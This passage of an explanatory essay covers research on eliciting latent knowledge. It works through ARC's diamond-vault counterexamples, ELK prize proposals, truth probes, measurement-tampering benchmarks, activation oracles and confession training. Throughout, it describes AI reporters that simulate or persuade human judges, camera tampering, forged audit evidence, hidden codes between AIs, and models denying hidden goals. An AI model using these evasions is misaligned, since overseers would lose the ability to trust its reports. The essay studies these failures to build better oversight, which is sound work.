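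People might also recognise the right translation once they saw it. ARC imagines that aliens simulating our universe give us the code, along with a program that turns the simulation into video. Working out the simulation's rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding the people and chairs in it while it runs might take only a few. ARC isn't satisfied, because it wants a procedure for recognising the right translation in any model. An ordinary search for a reporter whose answers look right could find the human simulator again.

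A mismatch makes it easier for an oracle to persuade the judge. The search for a better model doesn't itself reward persuasion much, since it selects changes mainly for how well they predict video. But a judge who can't interpret the resulting model needs someone to explain it. If the AI explains it and earns approval for the explanation, it can claim that a certain cluster of numbers is the diamond, and the judge will have few ways to dispute this.

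The labelling proposals repeat the pattern that Yudkowsky called the nearest unblocked strategy. Once the labels rule out simulating an observer, the closest remaining option is to simulate a perfectly thorough observer, and once they rule that out, an observer with AI assistants. Each patch still enlarges the set of plans that people can safely approve. Friedl and colleagues give the discovery of Neptune as a historical case of such progress. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had knowingly observed it, and Johann Galle then found it with a telescope in 1846. A better-equipped judge can likewise observe what others had to infer. But Friedl and colleagues' theorem about error-free labels still applies as long as some condition outside training would fool the judge.

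### Penalising complexity

That theorem assumes that training has no preference between reporters that do equally well. A *regulariser* is meant to create one. It adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. When all the labels are correct, the first term is the same for both reporters, and the penalty decides between them.

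One natural remedy is to penalise complex reporters. A human simulator has to contain a human's whole model of the world and a way of reasoning with it, while the direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. One could even train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A translator would then need only a few concepts, but a simulator would still need most of the human's model to work out what the judge would conclude.

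The breaker replies by making the predictor enormous. A human simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, but the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's model grows more different from the human one. ARC works through an example in the Game of Life, where people see only the number of live cells in each block. Their theory includes the five-cell object that moves diagonally and a four-cell object that stays still, and they call anything confusing "active". They also know some rough rules, for example that active regions settle into the four-cell object on 5% of steps.

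To find an object in the predictor's grid, the direct translator must store its exact pattern of cells. At one bit per cell, a pattern in a 3-by-3 box takes 9 bits, and an object that fills a 1,000-by-1,000 box could take up to a million. The human simulator stores only what people use to recognise the object, which is its number of live cells and the way it moves. Writing down a number up to a million takes about 20 bits, so a larger object hardly lengthens this description. If the objects people know are large enough, a penalty on complexity therefore favours the human simulator.

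It may favour a crude persuasive oracle even more. An oracle that has learned one good all-purpose reassurance only has to predict roughly when a judge can see that the diamond is gone. The rest of the time it can repeat that "independent checks confirm the reading", which takes very little storage and requires no translation.

### Penalising computation time

The human simulator also has to work out what a person would infer from the video for every question, while the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising the time a reporter takes to answer. They think this is more promising than penalising complexity, because reusing the predictor's work may save more time as the predictor grows.

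The predictor's size is a problem here too, because if it has ten trillion nodes, almost any question may require looking at a great many of them. In the Game of Life, a translator has to compare every cell in a large pattern, while people observe larger objects more coarsely, so the simulator's work increases more slowly. The penalty could still favor the translator if there were enough training questions on which human-style inference is very hard. Some inferences, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, are certainly hard, but they would be too hard for both reporters. The builder needs questions that the predictor has already answered in making its predictions and that a person could work out only with enormous effort. ARC has not found a way to guarantee such questions, but leaves the possibility open.

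A limit on computation time would restrain one kind of persuasion, in which an oracle drafts a thousand arguments and tests each on an internal model of the judge, because that search is slow. But training can do the search in advance and leave the oracle with habits that take almost no time to use.

### The robber who tampers first

Christiano and colleagues also propose a subtler penalty, based on all the computation needed to produce whatever the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator needs only the events that lead to it. Counting the reporter's own computation prevents it from avoiding the penalty by reading the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's computation.

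This sometimes does what the builder wants. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing the diamond, takes the stone and leaves, and an hour later the screen rips in view of the camera. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person would believe.

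The breaker then changes the order of events. A very competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it will keep showing the diamond whatever happens. The robber then decides whether to steal the diamond, and will do so only if nobody can find out. The tampering therefore settles what people will believe before the diamond's fate is decided.

Suppose the predictor works through one hour of events, and the reporter is penalized one unit for each minute it uses. The robber tampers at minute 5 and takes the diamond at minute 40, and the video ends at minute 60. Asked whether the diamond is still there at the end, the direct translator can answer at minute 40, when the diamond is gone for good, so its penalty is 40 units. A simple human simulator waits for the whole video and is penalized 60. But a third reporter stops as soon as it has an argument either that the diamond will be safe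 or that people will believe it is. The tampering gives it the second argument, so it answers "yes" at minute 5 and is penalized only 5 units. The penalty was meant to favour the direct translator, but here it favours a reporter that is wrong when tampering hides a theft, which is the case that matters.

Training could teach this shortcut even if every label is correct. Suppose the camera in some training videos freezes at minute 5 because of a harmless fault, and no robber comes. A reporter that answers only from what actually happens must follow the room for the full hour before it can answer "yes". The shortcut answers "yes" at once, which matches the label. The reporter thus saves 55 units each time by answering from a settled belief.

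The reporter can save even more computation if the loss punishes only answers that the judge confidently rejects. ARC points out in a footnote that the reporter could then stop once it knows that people are unlikely to be very confident that the diamond is gone, even if they wouldn't believe that it is safe.

Persuasion settles the judge's belief even earlier. In ARC's example, the robber settles it by tampering with the camera, but a persuasive oracle can do so with its answer. If the oracle has an argument that nearly always leaves a judge unsure, it can predict before minute 1 that it will avoid the penalty, and can answer without consulting the predictor. Penalizing the oracle for reading the predictor therefore rewards it for not learning whether the diamond is still there. By ARC's definition, its false answers would still count as failures to report latent knowledge, because the model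 as a whole had worked out that the diamond was gone.

ARC still sees something useful in the counterexample, because the shortcut reporter searches for arguments about where the diamond really is and so may contain a direct translator. If people could learn which other shortcuts the reporter used, they might remove those and keep the translator. ARC thinks imitative generalisation might reveal those shortcuts, by having people play the same penalised game with AI help and write down the tricks they use.

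### Penalising a reporter that fits many predictors

The direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might check whether a diamond is in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. If somebody rearranged the predictor, the translator's answers would no longer make sense. The human simulator reads only the video, so it would work with any predictor that represents video in the same way. ARC's next penalty is therefore roughly the logarithm of the number of predictors with which the reporter gives sensible answers.

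A complicated translator contains a lot of information about the predictor, because it records how the predictor represents each human concept. That information could also help describe the predictor. If the translator and predictor shared parameters in this way, together they might need fewer than the predictor and human simulator.

The breaker builds a human simulator that memorises what its predictor should look like. Before each answer, the simulator checks a random part of the predictor and outputs nonsense if it doesn't match. It therefore works with only one predictor and passes the test. Memorising the predictor takes parameters, but not many if the predictor is simple to describe. The Game of Life predictor, for example, has a vast number of cells but only three rules, so it can be simple to memorise and still very hard to translate.

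This penalty would cause the most trouble for an oracle that relied on stock reassurances, because "independent checks confirm the reading" fits any predictor equally well. But the oracle could add the same spot check and keep using the reassurances. The penalty measures whether answers depend on the predictor, and an answer can do so without conveying anything the predictor has inferred.

### Penalising inconsistency

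A judge who can't tell whether one answer is true may still notice that several answers are inconsistent. Two plans might use nearly the same actions and produce nearly the same video, with tampering obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only when it is obvious is probably reporting what people can see.

The earlier example, in which the judge misses the significance of a memory access, shows a less obvious sign of a human simulator. Across all plans with this step, the direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a successful defence 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected if the two were independent. The diamond looks safe in about half the videos, and in those cases the human simulator, like the judge, treats tampering and a successful defence as equally likely. It therefore reports each about 25% of the time overall.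 If the two were independent, it would report both in about 6% of cases, but it again does so in only about 0.5%. Its reports of the two are negatively correlated because either one would explain why the diamond looks safe. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising reporters for correlations of this sort.

ARC compares the method with a result about proofs. Suppose a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say at each point with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It therefore can't convince the verifier of any claim that would need more memory than that to verify. Two provers who can't communicate, like suspects questioned in separate rooms, have a harder time lying. Neither knows what the verifier is asking the other, so to lie safely they need a story that holds up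 under every combination of questions. They generally can't find one even in exponential time, so honesty is their best strategy for a much wider class of problems. ARC adds that two cooperating provers in separate rooms are much more powerful than the two competing provers used in debate.

A reporter that considers each video separately has no information about which other videos the judge will compare with it, and there are too many possible comparisons to list. ARC hopes that answering honestly would take less computation than inventing false answers that are consistent across all of them.

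ARC doubts that the hope holds in every case. In practice, people need other grounds for choosing between consistent stories, such as a preference for simple ones, so some false story probably passes the consistency checks. To pass the correlation test, a bad reporter can start from the human simulator's answers, find where they produce suspicious correlations, and adjust them in the opposite direction. This requires knowing which way the judge's expectations are wrong, and getting that from the predictor would take a lot of computation. But if the human model has size N and the predictor 10¹² × N, an intermediate model of size 2N might reveal the judge's errors with almost no extra computation. The adjusted answers could even look more consistent than honest ones, because they could overcorrect. ARC considers this counterexample far from conclusive, and thinks some consistency check may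 give honesty a large advantage.

Consistency checks would expose a persuasive oracle that improvised its lies, but not one that gave the same false account every time. For example, an oracle that claimed in one answer that the scale was working and in another that it had been broken since Tuesday would lose approval once the judge saw both.

The checks also require the human simulator to produce a set of answers that the judge will accept as a whole, where before it only had to predict what the judge would believe about each video. Its score now depends on how the judge reacts to the answers, which moves it from imitation training towards approval training, in the terms used here. A bad reporter that still scores well under this penalty has learned to manage the judge's impression, which makes it more like a persuasive oracle.

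If ARC had to use these methods immediately on a powerful AI, it would train many reporters with different penalties and labels, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. One honest reporter would then be enough to block a plan that involved tampering. This should also help against persuasion, because a persuasive reporter's reassurances could not override an honest reporter's warning. ARC warns that the argument fails if training rewards any reporter for saying alarming things, since the judge could no longer treat an alarm as a sign of honesty.

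### The ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in its contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Any proposal that seemed to overcome all the counterexamples ARC had already listed won a prize. A prize didn't mean that the proposal worked, and ARC published a new counterexample to each winning idea.

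One group of entrants noticed that the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, while the direct translator's answer depends on what happened. They suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter can vary its answers without making them true. It can use the predictor's state as a *random seed*, the starting number from which a program generates apparently random choices, to pick one of the situations the judge would think possible. Suppose the judge would be 90% sure the diamond is safe. The reporter answers "yes" for nine in ten internal states and "no" for the rest, regardless of where the diamond is. This reporter would persuade poorly because it sometimes gives the less believable answer. Under approval training, an oracle could instead keep its conclusion fixed and use the seed to choose among equally convincing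 arguments.

Other entrants wanted the reporter's answers to vary in useful ways. They proposed training a second AI to perform some task with the help of those answers, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and rewarding the reporter if the second AI did well. The two AIs might then develop a code in which, for example, the choice between "the diamond is safe" and "the stone is secure" carries one bit of information unrelated to the meaning. Removing differences in wording helps, but the reporter could still hide the code in answers to questions that the judge can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Those answers would inform the second AI but not the judge. The scheme also wouldn't prevent them from persuading the judge.

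Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should not change abruptly when the world changes slightly. In one example, a robber puts up a fake screen in one second, then halves the time with each new attempt. At the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives much the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on such jumps would penalize the simulator, and also any oracle that changed its answer at the moment the judge could no longer see the facts. But it is hard to measure how slight a change is. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its state only slightly but represents a large change in the world, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

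### A reporter that cannot model people

Other proposals were meant to keep any model of people out of the reporter. In one, called *mind-blindness*, developers first train a model to predict what a person would answer. They then train a detector to predict that model's internal activity from the reporter's, and penalize the reporter whenever the detector succeeds. The reporter can't avoid the penalty by merely appearing bad at predicting people, so it has to stop carrying information that would help predict them.

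Penalizing a reporter when a detector finds a model of the judge inside it seems to block persuasion, because an oracle that knows nothing about its judge can't work out which argument will fool the judge. The Alignment Research Center replied with the counterexample of a scrambled human simulator. Its extreme example is indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that could make a program usable only by running it, so that nobody could adapt its workings to another purpose. Much weaker scrambling would defeat the proposals in the contest. If the human simulator is far simpler than the direct translator, it is still simpler after scrambling, and the detector finds nothing. A scrambled model of the judge would also be as useful to a persuasive oracle as an unscrambled one.

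ARC's appendix on *weight-sharing*, the reuse of one part of a network by another, describes a further problem. A reporter trained together with the predictor would almost inevitably use the predictor's model of people, and could build its own if developers cut the connection. Some readers hoped that this model of people would help, since it makes even a Game of Life predictor complicated to describe and so harder for a bad reporter to memorise. Christiano and colleagues are sceptical, because the good and the bad reporter both capture how people answer questions, so that part of the predictor gives neither an advantage.

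Requiring mind-blindness would also penalise honest reporters. When the diamond is in plain view, the truth and the judge's belief are the same, so an honest reporter's internal record of the diamond predicts what the judge will answer. A detector meant to distinguish a record of the truth from a record of the judge's belief would have to be tested on cases where the two differ, and nobody has reliable labels for those cases. An honest reporter also has to represent people's beliefs to answer some questions, such as whether the guard knows about the theft.

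Persuasion also doesn't always require a model of the person. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, packing in checkable claims increased persuasion far more than tailoring arguments to the individual. Training could teach an oracle with no model of human minds to pack in claims simply because such answers win approval. Lacking that model would also hurt an honest oracle, because explaining the truth well takes some knowledge of the listener. It might know that the camera is looking at a photograph, but not that the judge could follow a remark about the stopped clock and not one about the voltage on a wire.

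## Reading the answer from inside the model

The reporters in ARC's proposals learn from a judge's labels or verdicts. Researchers have also tried reading a model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers pass to one another as it processes a text. The simplest tool for this is a *probe*, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that a statement is true.

Reading activations could remove the incentive to persuade that comes with approval training. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before training a probe on it, so the probe's output cannot change the model. That output is also only a number, so it cannot include an invented reading from the vault's scale. A persuasive oracle might write that the diamond is safe while the output of a probe on the same computation is a 3% probability that it is. The impossibility theorems of Friedl and colleagues do not cover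 methods with this internal access.

Selecting for the probe's output brings the incentive back. A planner that searched for plans the probe scored as safe would also find plans the probe misread, much as it could exploit a human simulator. Training the model to score well on the probe would likewise favor activations that the probe misreads. Even if the model is frozen, a probe may read what people believe about the diamond's location instead of where it is, because a good predictor represents people's beliefs.

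### A direction that behaves like truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which trains a probe without labels to avoid the errors that imitation training and approval training can teach a model. The method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for each. It then subtracts the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation, and does the same for the "no" statements, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

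The probe computes

p = σ(θ · φ + b)

where φ is the adjusted activation, θ and b are the numbers that training sets, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe gives the "yes" statement a probability of p⁺ and the "no" statement p⁻, its loss on the question is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Giving both statements 50% would also make it zero, so the right-hand term penalises indecision. Probabilities of 90% and 20% have a loss of 0.05, while 50% for each has a loss of 0.25. Training minimises the average loss, in the hope that few features of a model other than truth are both consistent and confident.

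Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any tendency to favour one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues did not test models that lie, but they did put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. They note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt rather than from copying mistakes.

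CCS also doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading scored better on the test set. This requires knowing the correct answers, though they suggest a way to choose without them.

### Finding Alice's opinion

A judge who is sure that the diamond is in the vault is equally sure that it isn't missing, so the judge's belief satisfies the CCS loss as well as the truth does. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that a probe with p⁺ = g(q) and p⁻ = 1 − g(q) has a loss of zero, where g(q) is any feature of a question that takes the value 0 or 1, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. The paper also proves that, with a small correction to the loss function, any probe, however unsure, can be converted into one that has the same loss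 but sorts the questions in any chosen way.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. Which probe training finds depends on inductive bias, as with ARC's two reporters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

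Another experiment comes closer to human simulation. The prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and included a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A model trained to follow instructions showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. Among CCS probes that differed only in their random starting points, nearly half then gave Alice's answer about companies.

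Farquhar and colleagues warn that their probes may not track Alice's beliefs at all. In the film experiment, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. That explanation fits the company experiment less well, because Alice had not yet given an opinion on the text in question.

More consistency tests might not help, since a simulated person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. One reply is that only a few features behave like truth, so people could list them and work out which one is the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there are so few, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the related problem that, after CCS removes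 the difference between "yes" and "no", the next most prominent feature may still not be knowledge.

Results also depended on the wording of the prompt. On questions about common misconceptions, one model's probes did better when the prompt introduced a careful professor. Without known answers, nobody would have a principled reason to choose that prompt. People might choose the prompt whose answers they found most believable, and the results would then depend on the judge's approval again.

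### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built models that can answer correctly but sometimes give a wrong answer. They fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets separately, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the arithmetic dataset, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so for "23 + 45 = 78" the model learns to answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob. Mallen and colleagues intended this to represent a model that copies its labellers' errors or one optimised to make convincing sales, so their test is relevant to both of the failures discussed here.

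They trained probes on prompts with Alice's name, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to read either one. They then tested the probes on prompts with Bob's name, where the two differ. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They expressed each result as a fraction of the gap between a floor, from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling, from one trained on correct answers.

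The best kind of probe, which used correct labels, recovered 89% of the gap. When trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it still recovered 75%, or an AUROC of about 0.79 between an average floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. CCS recovered 54% when trained on the same easy questions, but only 15% when trained, as its designers intended, on all the questions together.

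Probes worked best in the middle layers and became less reliable near the output. One explanation is that a model computes the correct answer first and adjusts it for Alice or Bob in later layers. If persuasive oracles also compute the correct answer before generating a persuasive one, a probe could read the correct answer from the earlier layers.

A weakness of the test is that the fine-tuning also taught every model to give correct answers for Alice, which may have made the truth unusually easy to find. An oracle that had learned only from a fallible judge would not have had this training. Bob's mistakes also follow simple rules, whereas a human simulator has to represent how a person reasons.

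### A vault written in code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reproduces ARC's vault as short computer programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each take actions, and then three checks measure the hardness and shine of the contents and print a description of them. In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and overwrites the functions behind the other two checks, so all three checks still pass after the robber removes the diamond.

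Training uses 5,000 trusted programs, whose actions are too simple to fool all the checks, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, every check passes even though the diamond is gone, but the learner has no labels identifying them. A reader can fit the trusted programs either by tracking the diamond or by predicting the checks. ARC described the same ambiguity with a human judge in place of the sensors.

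The technique that did best on two of the four datasets uses examples of failed tampering as training data. If the hardness check passes and the shine check fails, something has probably interfered with one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish such cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases in which every check passed. On the diamond programs, this and three other techniques beat simple baselines. Another dataset consists of stories about AIs that must reach a profit target and sometimes forge evidence for the auditor. The same technique did best on these stories but performed far worse than a probe trained on the correct answers. Some probes trained only on the trusted stories tended to score fake successes above real ones. No technique made much progress on a dataset about whether computer functions are correct.

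A probe trained on the activations behind a persuasive oracle's false answers that judges caught might also recognise the false answers that convince them. This would depend on the oracle computing both kinds of answer in much the same way, which is doubtful if its best arguments work differently from the ones that judges catch.

### Readers that answer in words

A probe answers one fixed question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An *activation oracle* is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholders. At each placeholder, the method takes an activation v from the other model and adds it to the copy's own activation h after rescaling it to the same length:

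h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Training used about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions another model had received, some were yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, and the rest required the activation oracle to predict the text just before or after the activations. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

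It was still usually wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) notes that such an answer is plain text with no indication of confidence. A fluent answer could therefore mislead a reader even though nobody had rewarded the oracle for being convincing.

An activation oracle can also fail in a way that closely resembles human simulation, by reconstructing the text that the other model was reading and answering from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some standard tests, a model given only the text did at least as well as methods that read activations. In the vault, the equivalent would be to recover the video from the predictor's activations and report what the video appears to show.

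In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make this shortcut less useful. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the later part. The activation oracle then had to answer from activations in the earlier part, and the questions were meant to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone. This made the oracle's answers more specific, although it still often invented details. On the secret words, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time, but this happened in fewer than a fifth of the cases.

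In the activation oracles' training data, the correct answer is whatever the model went on to write. If the model wrote misleading reasoning, an activation oracle that predicts it is scored as fully correct. The activation oracle would then be simulating the model's statements, which a persuasive oracle has learned to shape.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training a reader on a secretive model can make it worse at reporting the secret. They trained activation oracles on models that were hiding one of five words. In the clearest case, an activation oracle trained on an ordinary model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside the activation oracle that failed to report it.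 They conclude that a reader learns its own policy about what to report. The usual question about an oracle, whether it reports what it has worked out, therefore also applies to the reader.

Activation oracles have so far learned from fixed answers, so their training does not reward persuasion. Karvonen and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a future improvement. If the reward came from people's ratings of the explanations, this would again be approval training, on a subject where people can check very little.

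### When the method starts from the answer

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, combine several ways of working inside a model. Their method first locates features that are more active when the model reads the correct answer than when it reads wrong ones. It then verifies each feature v by strengthening and weakening it by a small amount ε:

score(v) = [P(y\* | h + εv) − P(y\* | h − εv)] / 2ε

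Here h is the activation, y\* is the correct answer and P is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The method keeps features with a high score, adds them to the activation and reads the model's new answer. Its accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 87.4% on three benchmarks, one of them based on the quirky models. The method's six results average 83.4%, although the abstract gives 84.7%. CCS scored between 65.9% and 81.2%.

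The method needs the correct answer to each question, y\*, as an input before it can find the features that supposedly reveal that answer. Its accuracy shows that it can push a model towards an answer somebody already has, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one. If a deceived judge supplied "the diamond is safe" as y\*, the same steps would look for features that made the model more likely to give that answer.

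Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied falsehoods that no researcher had planted. Their main subjects were two Qwen3 models from China, which often make false statements about politically sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have some of the knowledge. The test contains 90 questions and over 1,500 facts. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the facts, and another model checked them.

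Asking a Qwen3 model whether its own response was false worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well with less computation. Several techniques, such as showing the model examples of honest answers, made its responses more truthful, but none eliminated false responses. These results are encouraging for oracles whose training has distorted only some of their answers. But the self-assessment is also an output, so if training had rewarded the models for defending their false statements, this method might have failed while the probes kept working.

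### Whether the reader can simulate the judge

| Method | Source of the correct answers | A wrong reader that could also do well |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | None in training, but known answers settle which end means "true" | One that tracks any consistent opinion |
| Mallen and colleagues' probes | Datasets with known answers | One that predicts what the model will say |
| Roger and colleagues' probes | Checks that nothing in the trusted cases can fool | One that predicts the checks |
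| Activation oracles | Existing datasets, AI-written conversations and ordinary text | One that reconstructs the text |
| MechELK | The correct answer to each test question | One that promotes whatever answer it receives |
| Censored-model test | Other AI models | One that imitates those models |

None of these methods relies on a judge who faces a question beyond human understanding. If such a judge labelled statements about the vault, a reader trained on those labels could become a human simulator for the same reasons ARC's reporter could.

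However, the size of the reader matters. A linear probe is too simple to work out what a person would infer from a video, so it can simulate the judge only if the model already represents the judge's belief in a form the probe can read. An activation oracle is a whole language model and could do the reasoning itself. But a linear probe is also too simple to translate concepts that differ greatly from human ones, so it works only if the model happens to represent the truth along a single direction.

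### Telling a belief from other representations

A philosophical objection is that finding a representation of a fact doesn't show that the model believes it. The vault's predictor may represent what the thief or the guard thinks, or what a cleverer AI with the same sensors would conclude. Any of these could match the predictor's own view throughout training. The predictor might also have several parts that reach separate conclusions, and a reader could learn to rely on one that is usually right. That reader would fail if the part stopped matching the predictor's overall view.

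Some of a model's beliefs may not be represented explicitly anywhere inside it. A reader of activations may need to infer them, as a person watching a film infers that a week has passed between two scenes although nobody says so. It is hard to distinguish such inferences from guesses. The invented details in activation oracles' answers suggest that this is already a practical problem.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reply with a working definition. They count a model as believing a statement if any of three conditions holds: the text it has read contains clear evidence for the statement, the model asserts it once somebody removes a pressure to deny it, or the model has learned its training data in a way that required taking the statement as true. They labeled 163,016 conversations, mainly by the first condition, and trained probes to detect statements that a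 model believes are false.

They then compared a model that had a hidden goal with one that did not. Both models denied having the goal, and with their reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form. A probe still distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 99.5%. This is some of the best evidence that a probe can read more than the visible text. A person who saw only the denials would have no basis for believing one over the other, so a probe that predicted this person's belief could not have distinguished them.

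The definition still depends on someone knowing what the evidence shows, which pressure to remove, or what the training taught. Hollinsworth and colleagues also exclude misleading statements that are true. A persuasive oracle could therefore deceive its judge using only such statements, which their probe is not meant to detect.

Another reply is to test how a representation affects the model's predictions. Altering the predictor's record of where the diamond is should change its forecast of the weight on the scale, while altering its record of what the guard believes should change only its forecast of the guard's behaviour. The test has to use predictions rather than answers. MechELK's verification step measures which features make the model more likely to give an answer, and in a persuasive oracle, a feature that records what the judge is ready to believe could have that effect.

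### Interpretations that make the labels true

A further objection comes from logic, where an interpretation assigns a meaning to each word, and the same sentences may be true under one interpretation and false under another. Training a reporter on labels amounts to searching for a dictionary from human words to parts of the predictor that makes the labels true. Many dictionaries may do this. One might map "diamond" to the part of the predictor that represents eggs. The reporter's answers would then be faithful to its dictionary but give the owner no information about the diamond.

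Some of these matches are accidents. Suppose the predictor contains a million unrelated yes-or-no features and the judge has labelled 20 situations. A random feature matches all 20 labels with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so roughly one feature will match by chance. With 40 labels, a single feature is very unlikely to match by chance, but a reader can also combine features. If each activation contains 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit any labels on 4,096 linearly independent examples. Testing on new examples exposes these accidents, and the quirky-model probes passed such a test.

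Testing a reporter on new examples does not reveal whether the dictionary it uses to translate the predictor's state was built around the judge's beliefs. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in standard formal logic has some interpretation that makes them all true. A reporter could predict the judge's answers, then construct an interpretation of the predictor's state that agreed with them. If nothing required it to reuse the same dictionary, it could construct a new interpretation for each question. It would technically be a translator but give the same answers as the human simulator.

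Requiring one short dictionary for all questions would make this harder, but it could also rule out the correct dictionary, as ARC's penalty on complexity could. Alternatively, experts in interpretability could study particular parts of the network and label what each part represents. The labels would then depend on the predictor's structure as well as the scene in the vault. A reader trained on these labels would still learn the experts' systematic mistakes. Researchers might reduce such mistakes by following each concept from when it forms in training. For example, if the next batch of data teaches the model to recognise cats, they would know roughly when to look for its concept of a cat.

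Altering the predictor's state would also expose the dictionary that confuses diamonds with eggs, because removing the supposed diamond would change forecasts about eggs. This test is less useful in ARC's hardest case, where the vault's AI has arranged for every sensor to give the same reading whether or not the diamond is there. Changing the predictor's record of the diamond would then not change any forecast of the sensor readings.

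## Rewarding a model for honest reports about itself

A probe or an activation oracle has to interpret a model's internal state from outside. Another approach is to train the model to report on itself, since whatever it worked out while answering is still available when it writes the report. OpenAI tested this idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The model first answers the user as usual. Then, prompted by a system message, it writes a second output, which OpenAI calls a confession, about how well its answer followed its instructions.

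### Admissions that cost nothing

In a confession, the model lists the instructions and aims that its answer should have met, including unstated ones, and assesses whether the answer met them. It also lists anything that was ambiguous or called for a difficult judgement. A separate reward model, the judge, scores the confession on completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating on a task keeps whatever reward the cheating earned. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of the researchers, compares this to a tip line that pays callers for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they stole. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that the model trained on confessions a quarter of the time and on the tasks themselves the rest of the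 time, so no training example rewarded both.

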